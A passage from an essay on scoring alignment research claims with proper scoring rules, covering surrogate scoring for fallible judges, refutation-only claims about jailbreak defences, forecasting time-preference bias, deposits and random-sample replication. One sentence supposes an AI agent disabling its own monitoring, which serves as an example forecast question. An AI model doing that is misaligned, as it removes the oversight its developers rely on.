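At publication the authors don't know q, but they do know r, because they choose it. So q is the only uncertain number in the formula, and nothing squares it or multiplies it by another uncertain number. To find their expected score, the authors can therefore replace q by the average value they expect it to have. If that average equals p, their own probability for the claim, they expect

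p·S(r, true) + (1 − p)·S(r, false).

They would expect the same score from scoring against the truth itself. Under any proper rule, r = p is the best report when scoring against the truth, so it is also the best report when scoring against q. With the Brier score, the graded score equals (r − q)² + q(1 − q). The last term doesn't depend on r, so a scorer can use (r − q)² alone.

This scoring works only if the judge's q is unbiased given what the authors knew. A judge who knows everything they knew, learns more and reasons correctly meets this condition, because nobody can predict in which direction such a judge will disagree with them. A judge who is missing some of what they knew may be biased. For example, if the authors saw their probe fail on an unreleased model and left that out of the paper, the judge's q will on average be higher than the authors' p.

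The judge also has to be unbiased about each kind of work, not just on average across the field. A judge who overrates probes and underrates theory by equal amounts has no overall bias, but authors know which group they are in. If the probe's authors expect q to come out 10 points too high, their best report is 80% instead of 70%.

Lobbying has the same effect, and it helps those who exaggerated most. Persuading a judge to raise q by 10 points cuts the Brier penalty by 0.08 for authors who stated 90%, but only by 0.04 for authors who stated 70%. Authors who believe 70%, state 90% and then persuade the judge to raise q by 10 points expect a penalty of 0.17, while honest authors who don't lobby expect 0.21.

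A claim's stated probability can influence the verdict even if nobody lobbies the judge. Suppose a judge reads it first and ends up with a q that is four-fifths independent opinion and one-fifth the authors' own figure. Authors who believe 70% then do best to say 77%, because stating a higher probability also raises q. A simple precaution is to show judges the claim without its probability.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

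Most people find it easier to say "true" or "false" than to give a calibrated probability, and some of their verdicts will be wrong. Let e₁ be the chance that a judge calls a true claim false, and e₀ the chance that the judge calls a false claim true. With e₁ = 20% and e₀ = 10%, a claim that has a 70% chance of being true gets the verdict "true" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%. If the scorer treats the verdict as the truth, an author who thinks the claim is 70% likely to be true gets the best expected score by reporting 59%.

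Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, show how to remove this distortion when the scorer knows both error rates. There is a short way to derive their correction from the graded score. The argument above needed q to be unbiased, but it never needed q to lie between 0 and 1. So let q take the value a when the judge says "true" and b when the judge says "false", and choose the two so that q averages 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones:

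(1 − e₁)a + e₁b = 1

e₀a + (1 − e₀)b = 0.

Writing D for 1 − e₁ − e₀, the solution is a = (1 − e₀)/D and b = −e₀/D. Putting these into the graded score gives the two surrogate scores:

- [(1 − e₀)·S(r, true) − e₁·S(r, false)]/D, if the judge says "true";
- [(1 − e₁)·S(r, false) − e₀·S(r, true)]/D, if the judge says "false".

In the example D is 0.7, so a "true" counts as q = 1.29 and a "false" as q = −0.14. The probe's authors would get these Brier penalties:

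| | Stated 90% | Stated 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says "true" | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Judge says "false" | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Expected penalty, believing 70% | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The penalties are negative because they compensate authors for the times when the judge wrongly rejects a true claim. The last row is the same as it would be with an infallible judge, so authors again do best by being honest.

The correction assumes that once you know whether the claim is true, nothing else the authors know helps predict the judge's mistake. It also makes scores noisier. The gap between the two possible scores is 1/D times as wide as with a perfect judge, and the variance grows with the square of the gap. (A direct calculation for a score with two possible values shows that the variance formula printed by Liu and colleagues gives twice the correct value.) If the error rates add up to 1, D is zero and the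 correction fails. Liu and Chen (2018) prove in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* that this happens exactly when the verdict carries no information about the truth. A judge whose error rates add up to more than 1 is still useful, because the scorer can reverse the verdicts.

A scorer can estimate the error rates by giving judges old claims already known to be true or false. If there are none, the scorer can use Liu and colleagues' method, in which at least three people judge each of many similar claims. The scorer then measures how often one randomly chosen judge says "true", how often two both do and how often three all do. In the example, these shares would be 59%, 45.1% and 35.9%. The three shares give three equations for three unknowns, which are the two error rates and the share of claims that are true. Solving them shows that judges say "true" to 80% of true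 claims and 10% of false ones.

A second solution fits equally well, in which only 30% of the claims are true and the judges are usually wrong. To choose between the two, the scorer has to know whether more than half of the claims are true. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human forecasts and found that it assessed the forecasters' true accuracy better than existing methods that don't need the answers.

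The method also requires the judges' mistakes to be independent. If three judges always copied each other, all three shares would be 59%, and the equations would give error rates of zero. Three copies of one language model could come close to this, so using them to check each other could make a poor judge look perfect.

### How good are the judges?

No study has measured how accurately people or models grade alignment claims years later. The nearest evidence concerns research proposals. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten alignment researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

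Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred proposal A to proposal B, colleagues from the other pair agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion on its own didn't help (49%). Agreement was clearly higher, at 68%, only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after a discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept the cases where such a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that experienced researchers match the chosen answer on 77% of the resulting 92 pairs.

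So the 77% comes from cases selected for being easy. Someone grading alignment claims could also score only the easy ones, but the claims people disagree about most are often the ones worth scoring.

AI models did worse on the same pairs, scoring from about 41% to 60%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best result, Claude Fable 5's, was barely distinguishable from luck. In principle, a scorer could reverse the verdicts of the model that scored 41%, but only after confirming on many more pairs that it does worse than chance.

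Some of the models' failures look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals moved the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, though on a sample of only 18 pairs. Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions.

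The comparison with people also favours the people, because the researchers discussed their judgements and the models didn't. Commenters pointed this out on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter objected that neither side had enough resources for a considered opinion, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal.

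The reasons the researchers disagreed suggest that later judges would have an easier job. Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 17% to one person misreading the proposal. Three years of evidence can settle many of the factual disputes, and more careful reading can correct the misreadings. But 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, and no experiment will settle those. A judge should therefore grade whether the probe worked, not whether it was good research.

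The judge's accuracy affects how many claims surrogate scoring needs to detect exaggeration. Suppose the probe's authors make the same exaggeration in every claim, while a colleague gives the honest 70% each time. The authors' average penalty would be 0.04 higher. With a perfect judge, that difference would reach two standard errors after 84 independent claims. It would take about 330 claims with a judge who is right 77% of the time, and about 2,500 with one who is right 60% of the time.

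These figures wrongly equate agreement with accuracy. If two judges are equally good and make independent mistakes, 77% agreement means each is right about 87% of the time. If they share their mistakes, each could be right much less often. Either way, a 60% judge is useful only for scoring very large numbers of claims. AI agents now make that many claims, though no single research group does.

### Claims that can only be refuted

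No judge can ever confirm the claim that no later test will break a jailbreak defence, because a later test could always break it. Its authors can still state a yearly chance of refutation, h. They score log(1 − h) for each year the defence survives and log h for the year it fails, when scoring stops. As with the ordinary log score, higher is better. If the authors believe the risk is 15% a year but state 5%, they should expect a lower score than if they had stated 15%.

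| What happens | Stated 5% | Honest 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Survives three years | −0.15 | −0.49 |
| Fails in the second year | −3.05 | −2.06 |

The overclaim scores better than the honest figure if the defence survives, and even by the honest figure, the defence has a 61% chance of surviving three years. But the overclaim loses more if the defence fails, and the honest figure scores 0.07 higher on average for each year of observation (−0.42 against −0.49).

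This rule is proper because the yearly log scores add up to the log score for the whole history. With a 15% risk each year, the probability of surviving one year and failing in the next is 0.85 × 0.15, and the logarithm of that product, −2.06, is the sum of the two yearly scores. Authors can also state a different risk for each year, and they should if they expect attackers to improve.

A scorer doesn't have to wait for the defence to fail. Each year's term rewards an honest forecast for that year, so a total over two years is as proper as a total over ten. Stopping is harmless if the decision to watch the coming year depends only on what has already happened, or on something unrelated such as a grant running out. It distorts the scores if somebody can stop the scoring after learning that a failure is coming. Suppose the developer withdraws the defence in half of the years when it would have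 failed, just before the attack becomes public, and the scorer leaves those years out. The recorded failure rate falls from 15% to 8%, and the authors get their best expected score by reporting 8%.

A more common problem is that nobody tries to break the defence. If a serious attack would succeed 75% of the time but somebody mounts one only once every five years, the yearly risk of refutation is 15%. A far better defence, which faces a serious attack every year and is broken 15% of the time, has the same yearly risk. If claims are scored on whether they are refuted within a fixed period, authors can state a low risk for a weak defence because they know that nobody cares enough to attack it.

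The remedy is to measure time in hours of testing. The authors state the chance that the defence will be broken in each 100 hours of paid attack, and the scorer adds a term for each 100 hours. Survival then earns credit in proportion to the testing. Compared with a reference forecast of 30% per 100 hours, a stated 15% gains 0.19 for every 100 hours the defence survives. That comes to 1.17 for a defence that survives 600 hours and only 0.04 for one that survives 20, even if both have been public for three years. An attacker with the AI models of 2030 will get more done in an hour than one with the models of 2027, so the claim should specify the attackers' tools as well as their time.

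### A forum that reviews its own past

LessWrong members have reviewed old posts every winter since 2019. Each annual review covers the previous calendar year, so posts are 11 to 23 months old when it begins. Members first vote on which posts deserve another look. Anyone can then write a review saying what has held up, and authors often review their own posts. In recent years, a post has needed at least one written review to reach the final vote. Members can vote for or against a post, and strong votes use up a disproportionate share of a voter's budget.

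The result is a ranking of what the forum's members still find valuable, which is related to truth but distinct from it. Voters may rank a post highly because it introduced a useful idea, even if its main prediction failed. They don't compare outcomes with a probability stated at publication, and nobody has to state a rule for deciding whether a claim turned out true or false. Forgotten posts get no verdict, so readers can't tell from the review how often the forum's claims hold up.

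A single review at a fixed age can also be badly timed, because it misses any evidence that arrives shortly afterwards. A December 2022 post about CCS came up for review in December 2023, the same month Farquhar and colleagues published their proof. Posts about sparse autoencoders from October 2023 came up for review in December 2024, and the vote ended before Google DeepMind's negative results appeared in March 2025.

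Still, the review gets busy people to reread old research, which is hard to arrange. It would come much closer to scoring if authors stated a probability for their main claim when they post and reviewers stated q. The forum already has prediction markets on whether popular posts will finish in the review's top fifty, but those markets forecast the vote, not whether the posts are right.

### Hindsight and reversed verdicts

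People who know how something turned out tend to think it was predictable. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical episodes, some with the outcome and some without. Those who knew the outcome thought it had been more likely than those who didn't. When Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they hadn't known, they overestimated how likely they would have thought it, and they were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them.

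Hindsight can't change a probability that the authors recorded years earlier, which is a strong reason to record one. But it can still affect judgments about what they should have known. For example, someone who has read the proof about CCS can easily assume that Burns and colleagues must have seen the problem. A judge should therefore first decide whether the claim was true, using all the current evidence, and leave any question of carelessness to people who see only what was available at the time.

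A benchmark for AI models shows how to separate the two in practice. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models a copy of the research literature frozen at 2025, had them propose research and compared the proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The same frozen copy could go to people judging whether a claim was reasonable when its authors made it. (The benchmark's own score measures how closely a proposal matches what researchers went on to do, so it can't show whether they were right to do it.)

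Verdicts can also change more than once. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) adjusted CCS so that irrelevant features such as the random words affected it much less, but they did not solve the problem of distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it describes. A judge might reasonably have raised q a little in response. Graded scores make such revisions simple because the score changes in proportion to the change in q. Suppose that in 2030 a judge gives the probe a q of 0.3. The authors stated 90%, so they get a penalty of 0.57. If somebody finds in 2032 that the test had a software bug and the judge raises q to 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.17 and the scorer credits the authors with the difference.

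As long as each new q is unbiased given everything known before it, nobody can expect to gain or lose from later revisions, so the provisional scores are as proper as the final one. Appeals can bias q, because authors will contest only the verdicts that hurt them. If authors appeal every "false" from the judge with error rates of 20% and 10%, and the appeals overturn half of the mistaken rejections and a tenth of the correct ones, the error rates become 10% and 19%. A scorer who kept using the old rates would give authors who think a claim is 70% likely to be true their best expected score for reporting 84%. To avoid this, the scorer can re-estimate the rates after appeals or reopen every verdict on fixed dates, whether it was "true" or "false".

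## How delay distorts what people report

Even a perfect judge may reach a verdict too late to influence what authors write. The probe's authors can gain from a confident claim as soon as their paper comes out in January 2027, but they face no penalty for it until 2030. Suppose they gain b for each unit of stated confidence, so that claiming 100% is worth b more to them than claiming 0%. Suppose also that they give the later Brier penalty a weight of d. If they believe p and state r, they expect

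br − d[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)].

Setting the slope to zero gives a best report of

r = p + b/(2d),

or 100% if the formula gives more than that. With p = 70% and b = 0.1, the best report depends heavily on d:

| Weight on the later penalty (d) | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 90% |
| 1/6 or less | 100% |

At d = 0.25, the authors gain 0.02 from the extra 20 points and lose 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. A weight that low is plausible. d is 0.25 for authors who value a score in 2030 half as much as one today and see a 50% chance that anybody will ever score them.

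Delay distorts reports here only because the reward for confidence arrives immediately and the penalty arrives later. If b is zero, the honest report is best for any d above zero, because d only multiplies the penalty. When b is positive, halving it reduces the distortion exactly as much as doubling d. A journal could lower b by hiding the stated probability from reviewers until they have decided whether to accept the paper.

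Readers can't correct every claim by subtracting 20 points, because b and d differ between people. Someone looking for a job has more to gain from sounding confident, and someone about to leave the field has less to fear from a bad score. An author with neither motive would publish their true estimate of 70%, and readers who subtracted 20 points would take it as 50%.

### Predictions that can only come true early

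Impatience can also distort forecasts even when nobody rewards confidence. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) gives the example of a best-of-three series in which Alice has already beaten Bob once. A forecaster states the chance that Alice will win the series and is paid, based on a proper score, as soon as it ends. Bob would have to win both remaining games to win the series, so the forecaster can be paid after the second game only if Alice wins it.

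Let p be the forecaster's real probability that Alice wins the series and e the probability that she wins it in the second game. Let k be the extra value of an early payment, so that k = 0.2 means it is worth 20% more than a payment after the third game. Under the Brier score, the best report is

(p + ek)/(1 + ek).

If the players are evenly matched, p is 75% and e is 50%. The forecaster's best report is then 77% with k = 0.2 and 83% with k = 1. If the question is about Bob instead, the best report with k = 0.2 is 23%, not 25%. As with the multiplied scores, the distortion arises because the score's weight depends on the outcome, but here the weight comes from the forecaster's own impatience.

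Hoga and Lehmann also prove a version for forecasts of *when* something will happen. An impatient forecaster does best by multiplying the honest probability of each date by the value of being paid on that date, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. This can only shift probability towards earlier dates. For example, someone who thinks an event is equally likely at any moment in the next ten years, and who discounts the future at 10% a year, does best to put 62% on the first five years. An infinitely impatient forecaster would put all the probability on the earliest possible date.

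At least one skilled forecaster has admitted to thinking this way. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a comment on whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The commenter, who ranked in the top 1% on the forecasting site CSET-Foretell, expected to earn a lot of points if the answer was yes, but thought a no would probably take five years to resolve, and by then "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

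### Evidence from Metaculus

Hoga and Lehmann looked for the same pattern on Metaculus, which awards points soon after a question resolves. They sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions by hand. Of these, 775 had a fixed date, such as whether Republicans would control the Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 could come true at any time but could turn out false only at the deadline, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024. They then compared each of 202 active forecasters' records on the two kinds of question, reweighting the forecasts so that both kinds covered similar topics.

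The forecasters were close to right on fixed-date questions. For events that happened 70% of the time, their forecasts averaged about 70% on fixed-date questions and about 79% on open-date questions. For events that happened 30% of the time, the averages were 33% on fixed-date questions and 36% on open-date questions. The gap remained when Hoga and Lehmann kept only each person's first forecast on a question, or only the last.

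The gap is large enough to be a little suspicious. By the formula for Alice and Bob, moving from 70% to 79% requires a k of at least 0.61, yet the median forecast looked only 118 days ahead. Few people would value money now 61% more than money a few months later. Forecasters may lose interest in a question that fast, or something besides impatience may be contributing to the gap. Hoga and Lehmann instead suspect that their data understate the incentive, since many people prefer to be honest and some don't know how the scoring works.

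Hoga and Lehmann argue against the rival explanation that people simply misjudge this kind of event. They use 197 further questions that could resolve early only as "no", such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Impatience should make those forecasts too low, and they were lower than on fixed-date questions, though less clearly. They find it implausible that a cognitive bias would reverse direction like this.

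The reversal is evidence against a general habit of giving high numbers. It is much weaker evidence against a habit of expecting change, because anyone who overestimates Germany's chance of early elimination will also underestimate its chance of winning. The set of 197 questions was also too narrow for the full analysis, since most concerned competitions. An experiment that randomly varied the payment date for the same question would separate the two explanations, and Hoga and Lehmann call for a controlled experiment.

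Nobody has measured how delay distorts reports over the three to ten years that matter for many alignment claims. Most of Metaculus's long-range questions had not resolved when the study collected its data. Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to grow as the wait gets longer.

### A critic and a safeguard

Forecasts that a safeguard will fail have the same structure as forecasts about Alice. A critic who predicts a break can be proved right as early as next month, but can be proved wrong only at the deadline. Suppose the critic sees a 40% chance that someone will break a safeguard within three years, and values credit for an early break 1.5 times as much as credit at the deadline. The critic's best report is then (0.4 + 0.2)/(1 + 0.2), or 50%.

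Suppose the safeguard's authors and the critic both think the safeguard has a 60% chance of surviving. The safeguard's authors expect a score only at the deadline, and have the same b of 0.1 and d of 0.25 as the probe's authors, so they do best to claim 80%. The critic's published forecast implies a 50% chance. Readers see a 30-point disagreement, although both sides believe the same thing.

### When the scoring rule itself favours early events

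A platform's scoring rule can cause the same distortion even when forecasters are patient. Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell used what Sempere and Lawsen call a participation-rate weighted Brier score. In essence, the site added up a forecaster's daily Brier scores and divided by the number of days the question had stayed open. The first two weeks of a year-long question therefore made up the whole score if it resolved at the end of them, but only 2/52 of the score if it ran the full year.

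Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark and no chance afterwards. During those two weeks, the best forecast is

0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%.

Afterwards the forecaster drops to zero and loses almost nothing. The exaggeration can get worse on longer questions. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, the best first-day forecast is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, but their arithmetic leaves out the 1%.)

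Dividing by the question's scheduled length, even if it resolves early, fixes this by giving each day the same weight whatever happens. Metaculus does this by counting the remaining days as zeros. Its *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a question on whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. Without the zeros, forecasters could start near 100% and lower their forecasts later. The drawback is that people who were right early get small scores, which puzzles them often enough that the site has a standard answer. Metaculus announced a fix for early resolutions in 2016, in *New scoring system*, so a faulty average probably explains little of Hoga and Lehmann's result.

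People may keep a rule even after they learn of its fault. Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem during a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence agency IARPA. The other participants voted to keep the rule.

Average scores can also reward people for forecasting late. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, note that many studies average a forecaster's errors only from the day of their first forecast, so waiting for better information improves the score. They propose strictly proper alternatives that account for timing, including one that gives later errors more weight because later forecasts are easier. For safety claims, a scorer might instead give early forecasts more weight, since early warnings are more useful. Either choice is fine if the scorer fixes the weight of each date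 in advance and keeps those weights when a question resolves early.

### Fixed dates and growing rewards

Hoga and Lehmann think the best remedy in most cases is to score everyone on a fixed date. The scorer asks whether somebody will have broken the safeguard by 1 January 2030, rather than when somebody will break it, and awards no points until then, even if the break comes in 2027. Forecasters receive their points on the same date whichever outcome occurs, so impatience affects both outcomes equally. Asking about several dates recovers some of the information about timing.

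But a distant date makes the other distortion worse. The longer the authors wait for their score, the smaller d becomes and the more they gain by overclaiming. For claims that can only be refuted, the yearly log score avoids much of this conflict if the scorer awards it at the end of each year, because the waits are short and the authors receive each year's score on the same day whichever result occurs.

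However, a scorer can set a fixed date for awarding points and money but can't control when people give informal credit. If the safeguard breaks in 2027, people will praise the critic then, whatever the scoring date. On Metaculus, the rewards were mostly reputational.

Another approach is to make later rewards larger. Multiplying the probe authors' penalty by four would raise their d from 0.25 to 1 and bring their best report down from 90% to 75%. Bringing that report within one point of the truth would take a multiplier of 20. To cancel the bias towards early events, the rewards would have to grow at exactly the forecaster's discount rate, which the scorer doesn't know. If they grow too fast, the forecaster gains by predicting late events instead.

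Correcting the reports afterwards requires the same missing knowledge, and authors can also adapt to the correction. Suppose the scorer subtracts 20 points from every stated probability before calculating the penalty. Authors who believe 50% and would have said 70% will now say 90%, so the scorer still scores 70%. A correction may still help readers interpret old forecasts whose authors didn't know it was coming.

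### Deposits and clawbacks

If the authors pay a deposit at publication and later get back whatever remains after the Brier penalty, nobody has to collect the penalty from them in 2030. Suppose the deposit, together with money set aside for the test, makes them certain that the scoring will happen. Their d rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and their best report falls from 90% to 80%. It doesn't fall further because the refund still arrives in 2030, and they value money then at half its present worth.

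Deposits are also expensive for honest people. An author who believes and states 70% expects to get back 0.79 of a one-unit deposit, which is worth about 0.4 today if the delay halves its value. Few authors would pay 0.6 to state a probability if their rivals could publish without stating one. A funder could avoid this by holding back the last instalment of every grant and paying interest on it.

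With a clawback, the authors receive the money first and return it if the claim fails. The incentive is similar in theory, but somebody has to recover money that the authors may have spent. Banks have tried both deferred bonuses and clawbacks since the financial crisis of 2007–08, because bonuses had rewarded deals whose losses appeared years later. UK banks have to hold back part of the bonuses of staff who can put the bank at risk, and can reclaim bonuses already paid.

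Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp argue in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2021) that these rules can backfire. In their model, bankers take excessive risks because shareholders want them to. A rule about the timing of bonuses doesn't change what shareholders want, and they can respond to it by changing salaries or the size of bonuses. Moderate delays reliably reduce risk-taking only when the bankers have good offers elsewhere, and very long delays always increase it.

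An AI developer that wants reassuring safety verdicts could respond similarly. The probe authors' overstatement depends on the ratio b/d, so if a funder's deposit doubles d and the developer doubles the reward for confidence, the overstatement stays the same. Hoffmann and colleagues would rather make shareholders bear more of the losses. The equivalent here would be to make the developer pay when a safeguard it vouched for fails.

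### How long to wait

A longer wait gives the judge more evidence but makes the authors care less about the result. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) works out the best compromise for an employer whose worker makes one hidden choice with lasting effects. The worker is more impatient than the employer, so the employer has to promise more for every year of delay. The 2019 working paper mentions researchers as an example, since their patents and citations arrive late.

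Suppose the choice is between careful and careless work on a jailbreak defence. Survival is evidence of care if careless defences tend to fail sooner. The strength of that evidence at time t is

I(t) = 1 − (chance that a careless defence survives to t)/(chance that a careful one does).

I(t) starts at 0 and can only rise. If the worker already earns more than they could elsewhere, the employer should pay when I(t), discounted at the difference between the two parties' discount rates, is largest. Until then, the evidence grows by a larger percentage each year than the cost of waiting does.

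If careless defences fail at a rate of 40% a year and careful ones at 10%, and the worker's discount rate is 10 points higher than the employer's, the best time to pay is after 4.6 years. By then a careless defence is a quarter as likely as a careful one to have survived. If the gap is 20 points, the best time is after 3.1 years. So the more impatient the authors are, the sooner the scorer should settle for incomplete evidence.

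If the employer has to offer more to attract the worker, two payment dates can be better than one, particularly when evidence arrives in bursts. Evidence about alignment claims often arrives this way because each new generation of models allows new tests. A funder might therefore pay part after tests on the next generation and the rest after tests on a later one.

The theory is more useful for choosing the date than the payment. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, its best contract pays only for the best possible record. This encourages careful work but gives authors no reason to state an honest probability. A funder can use the theory to choose the date and a proper score to set the amount.

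Choosing the date also requires some idea of how quickly mistakes come to light. UK bank regulators had such figures when they cut the minimum delay for senior managers' bonuses from seven years to four. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025), 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking in recent years came to light within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three.

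Alignment research has no such figures. The verdicts on CCS and sparse autoencoders took 7 to 17 months, but in those cases somebody found the problem. Counting only known mistakes leaves out those nobody has found yet, so mistakes seem to surface faster than they do. The regulators' 70% may have the same bias.

### When nobody can settle the score

Sempere and Lawsen imagine Good Judgment asking, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, whether there would be a nuclear exchange within two years. They suggest that Good Judgment's participation-weighted rule might have led forecasters to exaggerate the risk. But anyone who expected an exchange to destroy the platform or kill the forecasters would have had an incentive to understate the risk.

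Let s be the chance that, if the catastrophe happens, the forecaster still receives a score and still cares about it. This has the same effect as the multiplier w on missed harm, with s in its place, so a forecaster who believes the risk is p does best to report

sp/(sp + 1 − p).

For a believed risk of 20%, the best report is 11% if s is one half and 2% if s is one tenth. As long as s is above zero, a scorer who knows it can restore honest reporting by dividing the score by s whenever the catastrophe occurs. If s is zero, the best report is zero, as it was for the employee asked about bankruptcy. There is then no score to divide, and a fixed date, a deposit or a clawback would not help either.

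One way around this is to pay the pessimist first: someone who fears a catastrophe within ten years borrows money now and repays a larger sum if it hasn't happened by then. The terms they accept should depend on how likely they think the catastrophe is, but they also depend on how impatient they are. A person who sees no risk and values money in ten years at 60% of money today will agree to repay up to 1.67 times the loan. A person who sees a 25% risk and values that money at 80% will accept the same limit, because 0.8 × 0.75 is also 0.6.

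To tell the two apart, the lender could offer both borrowers a second loan, with a repayment period too short for the catastrophe to be likely. That would measure their impatience, as long as they discount the near and distant future at the same rate, which many people don't. A scorer can avoid the problem by asking about smaller failures, such as whether an AI agent will disable its own monitoring at a named developer by a fixed date. People would still be around to settle those forecasts, though a good record on small failures is only indirect evidence of good judgement about a catastrophe.

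## Testing a random sample of claims

Many alignment claims could be tested this year, but nobody has the money to test them all. A scorer can test a few claims chosen at random and still give every author a reason to be honest.

Suppose each claim has a chance φ of being drawn for testing, and claims that aren't drawn get no score. As with conditional claims, this multiplies the expected score by a factor the author can't influence, so honest reporting gives the author the highest expected score whether φ is 100% or 1%.

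In Lehmann's example, asking people whether ten studies will replicate can bring out honest answers even if only one study is ever replicated. Strictly speaking, each of the ten must have some chance of being chosen for replication.

Testing only a random sample weakens the incentive to report honestly. At φ = 5%, the expected penalty for the probe authors' 20-point exaggeration falls from 0.04 to 0.002. Multiplying the tested scores by 1/φ, or 20, as decision markets do, restores it to 0.04.

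### Running the lottery

1. Authors register every claim in a paper, with a probability, a test and everything a tester would need to run it.
2. After registration closes, the scorer draws claims by a method nobody can predict or influence, such as the numbers from a public lottery.
3. An independent team tests the claims drawn.
4. The scorer divides each tested claim's score by its chance of selection.

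The claims to test have to be drawn after registration, because authors who knew which claims would not be tested could exaggerate those. The draw also has to be random, because if testers pick whichever claims look doubtful, false claims are tested more often than true ones, and the score's weight again depends on the outcome.

Authors should deposit their data and code at registration so that they can't avoid the test by withholding them. In SCORE, a large US programme that tested published social science, data were available for only 24% of 600 papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). When authors had shared both data and code, testers could at least approximately reproduce 91% of the results. That fell to 38% when testers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

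### How large the penalty has to be

If an overclaim gains its authors 1 unit and the scorer tests 5% of claims, the penalty must exceed 1/0.05 = 20 units to deter them. This assumes that a test always exposes an overclaim, but the probe authors' overclaim scores well if the probe passes. Overclaiming adds only 0.04 to their expected Brier penalty, so the scorer would have to multiply the penalty by 25 to offset a gain of 1, even when testing every claim.

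| Share of claims tested | Penalty needed if a test always exposes the overclaim | Brier multiplier needed to offset the gain from saying 90% instead of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 25 |
| 20% | 5 | 125 |
| 5% | 20 | 500 |
| 1% | 100 | 2,500 |

Even these multipliers make only the full 20-point exaggeration unprofitable. If the gain rises steadily with stated confidence, a 10-point exaggeration brings half the gain for a quarter of the penalty, so the authors would do best to say 80%.

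Few researchers could pay a penalty hundreds of times larger than what they gained. If the most they can lose is five times what they gained, perhaps the last instalment of a grant, the scorer has to test more than 20% of claims to deter overclaiming, even if testing always exposes an overclaim.

Capping large penalties also breaks the scoring rule, because it can reward authors for overstating their confidence. With a 5% sample, the scaled Brier penalty can reach 20. If the scorer caps it at 5, authors whose claim fails lose 5 whether they said 50% or 100%, but saying 100% means they lose nothing if it passes. Before the sample is drawn, an author who believes a claim is 70% likely to pass has an expected penalty of 0.075 for reporting 100% and 0.138 for reporting 70%. A better way to limit the penalty to 5 is to multiply every score by 5 instead of 20. Honest reporting then still gives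 the lowest expected penalty, though the incentive is only a quarter as strong.

### What a sample says about one researcher

Random testing makes individual records very noisy. With a 5% sample, a researcher who publishes 20 claims has a 36% chance that the scorer tests none of them. A researcher who honestly gives each claim a 70% probability expects an average penalty of 0.21, but the standard deviation of that average is 0.27, compared with 0.04 if the scorer tested all 20. A single tested failure adds 0.49 to the average penalty.

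With a perfect judge, it took 84 claims to detect the probe authors' habit of exaggeration. If only a random 5% of claims are tested, getting 84 tested claims would take about 1,700 published ones. That is more than anyone writes in a career, though a large group of AI agents could produce that many.

Random samples measure a whole field much better than they measure individuals. Testing 100 randomly chosen claims is enough to estimate what share of a field's claims hold up, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, whether the field has published 2,000 claims or 20,000. A funder could use such samples to compare large laboratories or types of method long before it could compare individuals.

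### Testing important claims more often

A scorer can test some claims more often than others if it divides each score by that claim's chance of selection. Suppose a field registers 1,000 claims, later work relies on 100 of them, and the scorer can run 50 tests. An overclaim gains 1, and the penalty can't exceed 5. If every claim has a 5% chance of being tested, the expected penalty is at most 0.25, which is too small to deter overclaiming. If the scorer instead gives the 100 important claims a 30% chance, the expected penalty for overclaiming on them rises to as much as 1.5, which is enough if tests reliably expose overclaims. The other 900 claims share the remaining 20 tests, so the expected penalty for overclaiming on those is small.

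The scorer should publish the chances before the draw. Authors then know how likely their claims are to be tested, and outsiders can check that nobody chose the multipliers after seeing the results. Readers also need the chances to interpret the results. If 18 of the 30 important claims sampled pass and 16 of the 20 others do, the raw success rate is 68%, but weighting each group by its share of all claims gives 78%.

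*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) suggests using forecasts to choose which claims to test, for example by testing more of the claims that forecasters doubt. As in decision markets, forecasters can stay honest if every claim still has some chance of being selected.

### Betting on replications

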